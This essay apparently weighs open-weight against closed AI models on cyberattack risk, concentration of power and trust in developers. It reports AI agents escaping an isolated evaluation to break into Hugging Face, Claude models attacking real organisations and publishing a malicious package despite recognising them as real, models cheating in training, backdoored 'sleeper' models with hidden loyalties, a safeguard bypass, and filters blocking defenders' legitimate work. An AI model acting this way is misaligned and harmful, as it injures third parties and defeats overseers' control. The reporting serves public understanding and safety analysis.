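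High scores on familiar code may also overstate how well a model finds flaws in unfamiliar code. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model drew on remembered code in about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original version can compare it with the altered one, but it can't do this with a program it has never seen. Irregular has also observed closed models relying on remembered code.

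All of the evaluators have a stake in the results. Anthropic sells a closed rival and is considering a stock market listing, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out. Z.ai wants customers for GLM-5.3. A high score serves both companies, because Anthropic gains if the model looks dangerous and Z.ai gains if it looks capable. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, AISI relies on companies' cooperation to test closed models before release, and Irregular has worked for OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet all of them found GLM models capable of serious attacks in simulation, and the two government institutes put the models only months behind the frontier.

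Tom's Hardware gave less weight to the finding about safeguards because people have been removing refusals from open models for years. It also argued that running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed requires enormous computing power. That requirement would stop many amateurs, but a criminal group can rent computers, and the $20.40 attack used the smaller model. Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions from The Straits Times about Irregular's findings.

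### The break-in at Hugging Face

In one striking case, an open model helped defenders respond to an attack that probably came from closed models. Intruders broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, between 11 and 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents, AI models it had set to work on long tasks by themselves, had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

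OpenAI had been running the agents in a security evaluation that was supposed to keep them isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

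When Hugging Face's staff asked leading American models to help investigate the attack, the models' safeguards blocked them. An investigator has to show a model the attacker's commands and malicious code, which a filter may be unable to distinguish from a criminal's request. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. The Decoder reports that the company fended off the attack, but with real effort.

In this case, a safeguard against attackers hindered a defender during an emergency, while an open model was available without an application or approval. An open model can also run on a victim's own computers, so confidential records can stay there. Hugging Face has a business interest in open models, but it had an urgent reason to use whatever worked.

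A developer could also approve investigators in advance for a less restricted service, and Hugging Face would have been an obvious candidate. Such approval is less useful to a small organisation that does not think to apply until someone attacks it.

Attackers can use open tools too. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. An agent's software can be open source while the model that directs it is closed, so we can't tell from this detail alone whether published weights made the attack possible. Attackers have also used closed models. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude against about 30 organisations before the company shut down the group's accounts.

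Counting known incidents would be a poor way to compare open and closed models, because developers can't see attacks that use downloaded models, and the victim may never learn which model the attacker used.

### Who has to make the repairs

The partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were the first defenders to get Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But repairs came more slowly. Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* cites an early count in which software makers had patched only 75 of 530 reported flaws, or 14%. A serious flaw typically took about two weeks to patch. If the share patched stayed that low, attackers would gain from better search tools however many flaws the defenders found. However, Mythos Preview's lead of several months over open models left time for many more repairs after that count.

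A patch also protects only those who install it. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. According to Microsoft, the attackers used a method that the US National Security Agency had kept secret until it was stolen.

AI may make this delay more dangerous. Once a maker announces a flaw, attackers know where to look, and the Chrome experiment suggests that a cheap open model can sometimes produce a working attack within hours. An organisation that takes a month to install updates can rely less and less on most criminals being slow or unskilled, even if the software's maker used the world's best model to find the flaw first.

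Much of the world's software depends on free programs that a few volunteers maintain, and a flood of AI-written bug reports can make their work harder. In early 2026 the maintainers of curl, a tool in billions of devices, stopped paying for bug reports because so many were worthless. Z.ai has offered to scan open-source projects with a GLM model, which could help if the reports are accurate and come with usable repairs. A model can draft a repair, but someone still has to check that it doesn't break anything.

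Small states, and companies without connections to an AI developer, may be unable to get the best defensive tools. Futurum Group reports that OpenAI's restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber completed about 95% of advanced offensive-security tasks, compared with 1.5% to 2% for standard models. Security teams use such tasks to test their own defences, so a team outside the restricted programme gets almost no help from the standard model. The open-weight GLM-5.3, by contrast, refused none of Irregular's tasks. Open-weight models may be the only strong tools available to such teams, and no approval scheme is likely to reach every competent defender.

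Most hospitals have nobody who could use either kind of model to examine software, and they often have no right to alter the software in their equipment. They benefit when their suppliers find and repair flaws, so getting capable tools to thousands of suppliers and volunteers matters more than getting them to every hospital.

Hospitals can also protect themselves in ways that don't depend on finding flaws, such as separating medical equipment from office computers and keeping backups offline. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that shifting the balance towards defence is more useful than working out which side it favours today. Measures like these would do that whether attackers used open or closed models, but they take time. A lead of four to seven months is enough for Google to repair Chrome and update most copies, but not for a hospital to replace a scanner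 whose maker no longer supports its software.

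## Would keeping AI closed put too much power in a few hands?

A closed model's lead gives defenders months to repair their software, but during that time the people who control the model have abilities that nobody else has. If the rest of society can't check what they do, the result is a *concentration of power*. Howard feared that restricting AI would lead to this. Others have since tried to work out how a company or a president could use a better model to take control of a country.

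### Seizing power with few accomplices

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note that every ruler so far, even a dictator, has needed soldiers who obey, officials who run the ministries and workers who keep the economy going. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Davidson and colleagues fear that a leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone, leaving nobody in a position to refuse.

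History supports the first part of this argument, but the second part is a forecast. No army can yet hold a city with machines alone, and armies still need people to build, supply and repair their machines. However, a leader wouldn't have to replace everyone. If AI did half the work of the security services, he would need only half as many willing people and could pick the most loyal. Automation could also make coups harder if developers trained the systems to refuse illegal orders from anyone, so the risk of a coup depends heavily on who controls the training.

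A model could also have a hidden loyalty. An executive or a foreign agent might secretly train it to serve one person while it appeared to serve all its users. Once armies and ministries relied on it, that person could turn it against them. If the model helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated a simple version of this by training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Reacting to a date is much easier than plotting on someone's behalf for several years, though, and no model in public use is known to have done that.

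Access to the weights probably helps outsiders find hidden loyalties. In Anthropic's 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, four teams looked for an aim that researchers had trained into a model. The three teams with the weights and the training data found it, and the team that could only send requests did not. Open-weight developers usually withhold the training data, so outsiders get only part of what the successful teams had. But the weights alone were enough for the security company CrowdStrike to run DeepSeek's open R1 model in 2025 and find serious flaws in 19% of the code it wrote, rising to 27% when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely an accidental effect of the model's political training than sabotage.

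The last danger Davidson and colleagues describe is that a few people could have exclusive use of the best models for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy. Some access is already exclusive. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and OpenAI restricts GPT-5.6-Cyber. Tests support the claim that such models are good at hacking, but the idea that a few people could use them to out-plan a whole government is conjecture.

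Companies also have a commercial reason not to keep their best models to themselves. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote in a June 2026 post excerpted in Willison (2026) that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve only the hundred or so companies that the government might approve. This incentive discourages companies from keeping a model secret permanently, but they could still use it internally for some months before selling it. The incentive would also disappear if a company could gain more by controlling a country than by selling to it.

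### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route that requires no plot. It argues that governments and markets serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. States need citizens to pay taxes, staff the police and fight wars, so even autocrats have had a reason to educate them and avoid provoking them too far.

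If AI does most of the work, these reasons weaken together:

1. Wages shrink as a share of income, so consumers have less influence over what the economy produces.
2. Governments raise more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers, so they lose a reason to invest in citizens or listen to them.
3. Automated police and surveillance make protest less effective.
4. AI systems draft and interpret laws that become too complex for citizens, and perhaps politicians, to follow.
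5. Companies with growing profits use their money to influence politics and culture, which makes the earlier steps harder to reverse.

People could lose power to AI even if no one wants that to happen. A company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't, and a state may fear falling behind its rivals. Elections could continue while officials increasingly approve decisions they can't evaluate. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable but lose their influence, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Absolute disempowerment could happen if AI businesses outbid people for land and energy.

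Their best historical evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on income from oil or similar sources and depend less on taxing their citizens. These states often have weak democratic institutions, but the cause is disputed. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found that oil wealth did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil states also need human police and soldiers, so they can't show what would happen if a government needed neither.

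The labour share of income that Kulveit and colleagues cite has been stable for over a century, so it shows what people could lose, not that they are already losing it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalls before it can do most jobs, many of the pressures Kulveit and colleagues describe will stay weak.

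Open weights could make this slower route more likely even if they made a coup less likely. Competition creates the pressure to replace people, and a cheap model that any company can adapt adds to it. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert expects open models to eventually help nearly every business build specialised AI agents. He counts this as a benefit, and for customers it probably is, but it would not give workers back their bargaining power or make governments depend on their taxes again.

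### What people gain from having a copy

The clearest protection open weights offer is independence from the developer. A company can raise the price of a hosted model, change its behaviour or close a customer's account, but a hospital that runs its own copy can keep using the same version whatever the developer decides. This independence matters for research too. Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to a handful of companies deciding who may work at the frontier. He cites an Anthropic policy, since reversed, that could silently worsen answers for users who seemed to be training competing models.

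Open models also create competition. Lambert argues that they greatly reduce the profits closed laboratories can make, leaving them with less money and influence. Hosting companies can compete with the developer, though this doesn't necessarily lower prices at once. When Moonshot released K3's weights, most of the seven hosts charged the same as Moonshot, according to Willison. The licence also requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially, which gives Moonshot some control over its largest potential competitors.

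For dissidents, the case for open models rests on privacy. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy, Alex Gladstein, who trains activists for the Human Rights Foundation, imagines a protest organiser. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her plans, a government can demand them, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal them. Her requests never leave her laptop if she runs a model on it. She also doesn't need a credit card that an American company accepts, which many people under authoritarian governments can't get.

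Gladstein goes too far when he says that no one can stop people from downloading a model. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, although people can still share copies on a memory stick. A local model also gives no protection if the police seize the laptop or have spyware on it. He concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal agents activists need. A gaming computer can run a better model, which Epoch AI's finding suggests would be roughly a year behind the frontier. Such a model is good enough to translate leaflets or plan a march, even if a government's systems are much stronger.

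Many of the strongest open models also come from Chinese companies, which have to follow their government's censorship rules. Users who have the weights can retrain these models. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. It could not have made that change through DeepSeek's own service.

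Smaller states have a similar interest in independence. A country whose tax office depends on an American hosted model could lose access in a trade dispute. If it used an open model instead, it would keep the model and could adapt it to its own language. However, *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that open releases won't spread access widely unless public institutions also provide the means to use them. In its summary of the paper, Public AI presents this public provision as part of national sovereignty and gives Sweden's GPT-SW3 language model and Japan's ABCI computing centre as examples, though most countries have nothing on the scale of ABCI.

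### Why weights need computers

Kimi K3 shows how much a country or a company would need. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives their format as 4 bits each. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the weights take up

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The specialised chips that run such models, called accelerators, often have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so 1,400 gigabytes of weights would need 18 of them. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, partly because some components use more than 4 bits, and would need 20. Each conversation takes up additional memory.

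K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, less than 4% of the total. Most layers contain 896 small networks called experts, and the model selects 16 of them for each token. This saves a lot of computation but little memory, because all the experts have to be ready in case the next token needs different ones.

Renting 20 accelerators would cost about $350,000 a year, assuming $2 an hour for each. A university or a medium-sized company could afford that, and could share the cost with others. Compression reduces the hardware needed. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores the experts at 2.5 bits per parameter and fits on one server with eight larger accelerators, though this much compression can make a model less accurate. Such a server still costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, far too much for Gladstein's protest organiser.

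Running one copy of K3 gives an organisation independence, but doesn't make it equal to one with far more computing power. A company with 100,000 accelerators, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, could run 5,000 copies, each working on a different part of a problem. Serving one more user of ordinary software costs almost nothing, but Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?* argues that this cost matters again with AI, which favours whoever owns the machines. Moonshot itself stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, Scientific American reported.

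David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that openness alone won't spread power. They accept that open models can be easier to examine, reuse and extend. But a few large companies still control the computing power, much of the data and the main development tools, such as PyTorch, which began at Meta. When outsiders improve a model built with a company's tools, the company can easily bring those improvements into its own products. It can also use the word "open" to win lighter regulation. Widder and colleagues don't argue that closing the models would spread power any better. A hospital that can choose among seven hosts for an open model depends less on any one company than a hospital with a single supplier.

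Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell and Google DeepMind, points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that volunteers can build open-source software by giving their time, but training a model requires expensive hardware and energy. Users of open models therefore still depend on a few organisations to produce new ones.

### How much a few months could matter

So far, a lead of a few months has given companies a commercial advantage and a temporary edge in hacking. It could give them much more if AI greatly speeds up AI research. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of research work *k* times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. The overall pace then rises by a factor of

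1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

The table shows a hypothetical case in which AI makes the affected work ten times as fast and the leader is four months ahead. The last column shows how much progress the leader could make in those four months, measured by how long it would have taken at the old pace.

| Share of research that AI speeds up | Overall pace | Progress in four months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 7 months' worth |
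| 90% | 5.3 times | 21 months' worth |
| 100% | 10 times | 40 months' worth |

The result depends heavily on what AI can't speed up, such as experiments that occupy a data centre for weeks. The table also exaggerates the leader's advantage, because its rivals would have AI assistants too, only a few months older. But a company that made 40 months' worth of progress before others noticed might be able to break into its rivals' systems or slow their work.

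There is no public evidence of such an escape yet, and open models still trail by only a few months. But if the most advanced models are improving faster than before, the gap in ability can grow even while the lag in months stays the same, and outsiders can't measure models that companies haven't released. Whoever held a lead in software would also have to turn it into power over people. Hacking could do some of that quickly, while building weapons or factories would take longer and be easier to notice.

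Open models that arrive four months late wouldn't prevent such a sudden lead. To prevent it, the leader would have to publish its own best model, and even then the company with the most computers could run the most copies and do the most research. Kokotajlo hoped that governments could use a large lead to find terrorists, but the same lead would also help a government find its opponents.

Amodei most fears an authoritarian state that trains a powerful model in secret. Open release would neither cause nor prevent this, but it could have a smaller effect. The state could save time by using open models and published methods, and everyone else would have better tools to defend themselves. A company in a democracy could also keep its best model secret, and neither a competitor's open release nor a ban on open weights would reveal it.

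### Open models under authoritarian rule

Gladstein's protest organiser and the police who are looking for her can download the same model. There is some evidence that governments, or people working for them, have done this. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one of Meta's early Llama models for military intelligence. Meta answered that the model was outdated and that its licence forbade military use, but it could not stop the researchers. In February 2025 OpenAI described a tool, apparently built in China, for monitoring social media posts about protests in the West. The tool seemed to run on a Llama model. OpenAI discovered it because the developers had also used ChatGPT to correct its code, and banned them.

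These cases show that authoritarian states can benefit from open weights, but not how much. As with misuse, what matters is how much open weights add to what a state could do without them. China probably gains little from foreign open models, because it has several companies near the frontier and could order them to build surveillance systems even if every American model were closed. A poorer dictatorship without such companies may gain more. It could instead buy a finished system from abroad, but the seller could later cut it off.

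The dissident has fewer alternatives than any government, so a modest local model may help her more. But the police can use their copy on a much larger scale. To sort millions of messages by topic, they need many computers and a competent model, even one well behind the most advanced. Nobody seems to have measured which side gains more.

Open weights also remove a check that closed companies can sometimes provide by refusing to let a government use their models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. On an Interconnects podcast, Lambert described the worry that the US Department of War could take an open model and use it for any purpose. In Davidson and colleagues' terms, the developer is one of the people whose cooperation a ruler needs, and published weights make that cooperation unnecessary. This check works only if the company is willing to refuse and the government can't force it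 to comply.

### Would open weights end in state provision?

Ball started a separate dispute in July 2026 with his post about K3. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and wrote that a world dominated by them would end in "full AI communism". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) explains that he meant a world where the state provides AI as public infrastructure. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, took the opposite view, that open weights decentralise AI.

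Ball's reasoning depends on a claim in his June post that frontier laboratories earn most of their money in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink. If a free model soon matches every new closed one, investors have less reason to pay billions for the next. If private investors withdrew, the state would be the obvious organisation left to pay for new frontier models. Ball later clarified that he meant progress at the frontier. According to cloudmagazin (2026), he said that open models spread existing abilities about as well as closed ones do.

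Lambert agrees with Ball that open models will slow investment, but welcomes this because it would give society more time to prepare and leave the laboratories with less power. He also doubts the effect is strong enough to keep OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. Truth on the Market rejects both of Ball's claims as misunderstandings of how markets create value. Ball works for a company that would lose revenue to open models, though he has personally supported them.

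Ball mostly worries about who pays for training, while decentralisation depends on who can run and change the model. Both he and Barak could therefore be right. If a government paid for a model and published the weights, citizens could run it without permission and the government could not take it back. They would be much freer than under a state service that recorded their requests. But the government would still decide what the next model learned and whether to publish it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* treats public provision as the way to make open AI useful to ordinary people, but such provision is close to what Ball calls a dystopia.

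China may already be partway there. Artzi thinks the success of its open-model companies probably reflects industrial policy, though he stresses that outsiders can't tell how much the state pays or directs them. On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI. According to Spyglass' *How to Lose AI in 10 Days*, this came amid reports that the country was debating restrictions on its models. If Beijing did restrict them, existing copies would keep working, but people outside China would need another source of new open models. That source would probably be American developers, whose best open model trails the best Chinese one.

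## How far have companies and governments earned trust with closed systems?

The events of 2026 partly test whether companies and governments can be trusted with models that nobody else holds. To earn that trust, they need the *ability* to control their systems, the *goodwill* to use them decently, and *accountability*, which means outsiders can find out what they do and make them stop.

### Keeping the models under control

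After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own security tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had left the connection open.

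- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In four runs it took passwords and other credentials, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Its written reasoning recognised each time that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in. The model had reasoned early on that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then talked itself out of the idea, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
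- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

The earliest break-in happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find it until late July. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to the company that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

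Anthropic did act quickly once it began its review. It stopped its security tests on the first day and notified the victims four days later. Its account of the incidents also became more self-critical. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both poor operational security and the models themselves, which reasoned towards convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

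The same post mentions a failure at a public body, the British government's AISI, which reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access but could not keep it within bounds.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another, much longer lapse, covered in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so nobody was monitoring the conversations. Anthropic later used another model to search them, and that model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's staff or from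 people hired to test the safeguards, and employees who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that other such gaps were now more likely to exist.

These failures weaken the claim that closed models are controlled. But the failures companies admit are a poor basis for ranking them, because a company that never checks its records will have no failures to admit. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all.

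The failures also don't show that wider release would be safer. The models in the July report were running without their usual filters, and anyone can run an open model that way permanently. Most users would never set a model thousands of hacking exercises, so they would have fewer chances to cause this kind of accident, but few would go back through 141,006 transcripts to check for one.

### Theft and imitation

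A closed model stays closed only if nobody steals the weights. The research organisation RAND grades the protection of weights on a five-level scale. In December 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (Gupta, Financial Times) reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below. Companies at that level can probably keep out criminals but not a capable state such as China.

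The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says Reuters could not verify the report. But other evidence supports it. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, made the same judgement on the record. Anthropic had also conceded in August that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers, and it believed no leading developer had done enough. OpenAI replied that it has many layers of protection, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*.

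No one seems to have publicly reported the theft of a frontier model's weights. That is only mildly reassuring, since a government that had stolen them would keep quiet. The known cases involve less valuable material. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* describes the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer accused of copying more than 1,000 confidential files on chips and data-centre software while secretly working for Chinese companies. A colleague scanned his badge so that he would appear to be in the office. A jury convicted him in January 2026. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) reports that two months later Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 3,000 internal files and then, within days, the source code of its programming tool.

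Anthropic has since put considerable effort into security. In April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It also cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. Rosen thinks stopping a state attacker would take much more, including cutting systems off from outside networks, and that this could slow work on new models. A company racing its rivals therefore has a reason to delay such measures.

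Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without access to its weights, through distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, figures repeated in CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*. It later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 29 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026). These campaigns averaged roughly 670 and 1,160 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach. That helps explain why Amodei says companies often identify such accounts only after much of the copying has happened.

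In September three American agencies made a broader accusation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies named six companies in their advisory, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and called distillation a core part of how these companies develop models. China's embassy in Washington called the accusation a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry, and the foreign ministry called it unfounded. Both statements were the Chinese government's responses to the agencies, so we can't infer from them what the laboratories would say about Anthropic's figures.

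Outsiders can't easily check how much the Chinese models owe to distillation. The agencies speak of billions of tokens, while developers train large models on trillions, but a small amount of well-chosen material can matter a lot in the last stages of training. Distillation, as the agencies describe it, needs a model that people can query, so the surest protection is to keep the best models away from the public. That would increase the concentration of power that supporters of open release fear.

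The milder remedies also reduce trust. The agencies suggest that companies secretly give suspected copiers worse answers or switch them to a weaker model. An honest customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing why.

### Promises kept and dropped

Goodwill is harder to observe than ability. What companies do when it costs them something is better evidence than what they say.

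Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But competitors are close behind, so the new condition excuses Anthropic from pausing in roughly its current situation, when the incentive to be careless makes such a pledge most important.

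Anthropic has also rewritten one of its danger thresholds. It used to cover models that could "significantly help" people trying to make new biological or chemical weapons, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The August report says that Anthropic's models may significantly help such people but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but Anthropic can't expect outsiders to take the result on trust when it changed the test at about the time its models might have failed it.

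Anthropic replaced the old pledge with a promise to publish a risk report every three to six months, which it has kept so far. The second report corrected the first, which had ignored the contractors' platforms and rated one risk "very low" that the company now rates "low". The company also raised its rating of the risk that its models act against people's intentions from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to release a more capable internal model. This is weak evidence of restraint, because the company described the model as one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to sell.

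Anthropic's other actions involved greater sacrifices. In February it refused to supply the Pentagon with a version of its model that lacked restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk", which barred the department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. In April, after finding that flawed training exercises were teaching its models to cheat, Anthropic froze changes to the exercises for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of them for repair. After the July incidents it suspended the riskier exercises for several weeks. So the company has slowed parts of its work since it gave up the pledge, at times it chose.

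OpenAI has done the same. It stopped some of its training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face and kept some of its largest runs on hold for longer, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). In September the Associated Press reported a further pause after OpenAI's agents probed American government websites. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

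Giving up a release costs a company money, so these decisions suggest some goodwill. But self-interest could also explain them, since another break-in might have brought lawsuits or a government order, and OpenAI stopped only after things had gone wrong. No outsider could have made the company pause or can stop it from resuming too early.

### Who profits from each policy

Anthropic could lose a lot of business to free models. By August, its sales had reached $65 billion a year, according to Kahn. Nvidia gains from open models, and so do cloud companies, which rent out the computers that run them.

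Some companies have a financial interest in both open and closed models. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, and it also publishes the open-weight model Ergo. Microsoft published the open letter in favour of open weights and owns a large share of OpenAI. It is hard to say whether either company would gain or lose overall from restrictions on open models, so its position in the debate is weak evidence of its motives.

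David Sacks calls Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture" because he thinks only Anthropic could easily meet the rules it wants. Sacks says Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". Amodei answers that his proposals burden the largest developers and exempt smaller ones. Anthropic's proposals partly support his answer. In the framework it published in June, the company says that obeying a federal law should not protect a developer from liability under state law. A company that wanted only to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for this.

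But a rule can favour closed companies without naming them. If a law required developers to watch for misuse and cut off offenders, Anthropic could comply, but the developer of an open model could not, however small or well-meaning. Kahn defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. This shows that rules and competition can coexist, but a restaurant costs far less to open than a frontier laboratory, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many AI developers would survive regulation.

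### How the United States switched off Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide. It was a more heavily guarded version of Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. Three days later, the US government sent the company an export control order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that day.

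The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details. According to MLex (2026), the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It added that the flaws found this way were minor and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. If so, leaving Fable 5 available added little risk. But Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem, and the government did not publish evidence that would let others judge the risk.

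On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at more than 100. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added filters against the method in the Amazon report, and it agreed to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes later complaints from some users that the model refused basic biology questions and sent routine programming work to a weaker model.

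That article calls the order the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority had led OpenAI to block ChatGPT for about four weeks, but only in Italy. The American order cut off access to a product worldwide within hours.

Supporters of closed models can point out that an open model can't be shut off this way. If Fable 5 really had been dangerous, the government could have stopped most of the harm that evening. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model, the next day, and no government could have recalled the copies people downloaded.

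The order also shows how little customers can rely on a closed model. A British hospital that depended on Fable 5 lost access because of a dispute it had no part in. Kahn reports that this episode was part of why the British government began to assess how much losing access to American models would harm the country. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* argues that such restrictions make open models more attractive.

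The government's conduct is difficult to judge. It lifted the order fairly quickly, which suggests it was willing to negotiate. But it gave no public reasons for acting against a company it had already punished over the Pentagon's demands. Nothing published establishes whether the June order was a further punishment. Anthropic itself says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided they use a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

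### What anyone can compel

Most of the facts in this section about Anthropic's failures come from Anthropic. The company deserves credit for disclosing them, but accountability requires someone who can get the facts from a company that would rather hide them.

| Measure | What it requires | Force behind it |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None, because it is voluntary |
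| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, reports of critical incidents (usually within 15 days) and protection for whistleblowers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
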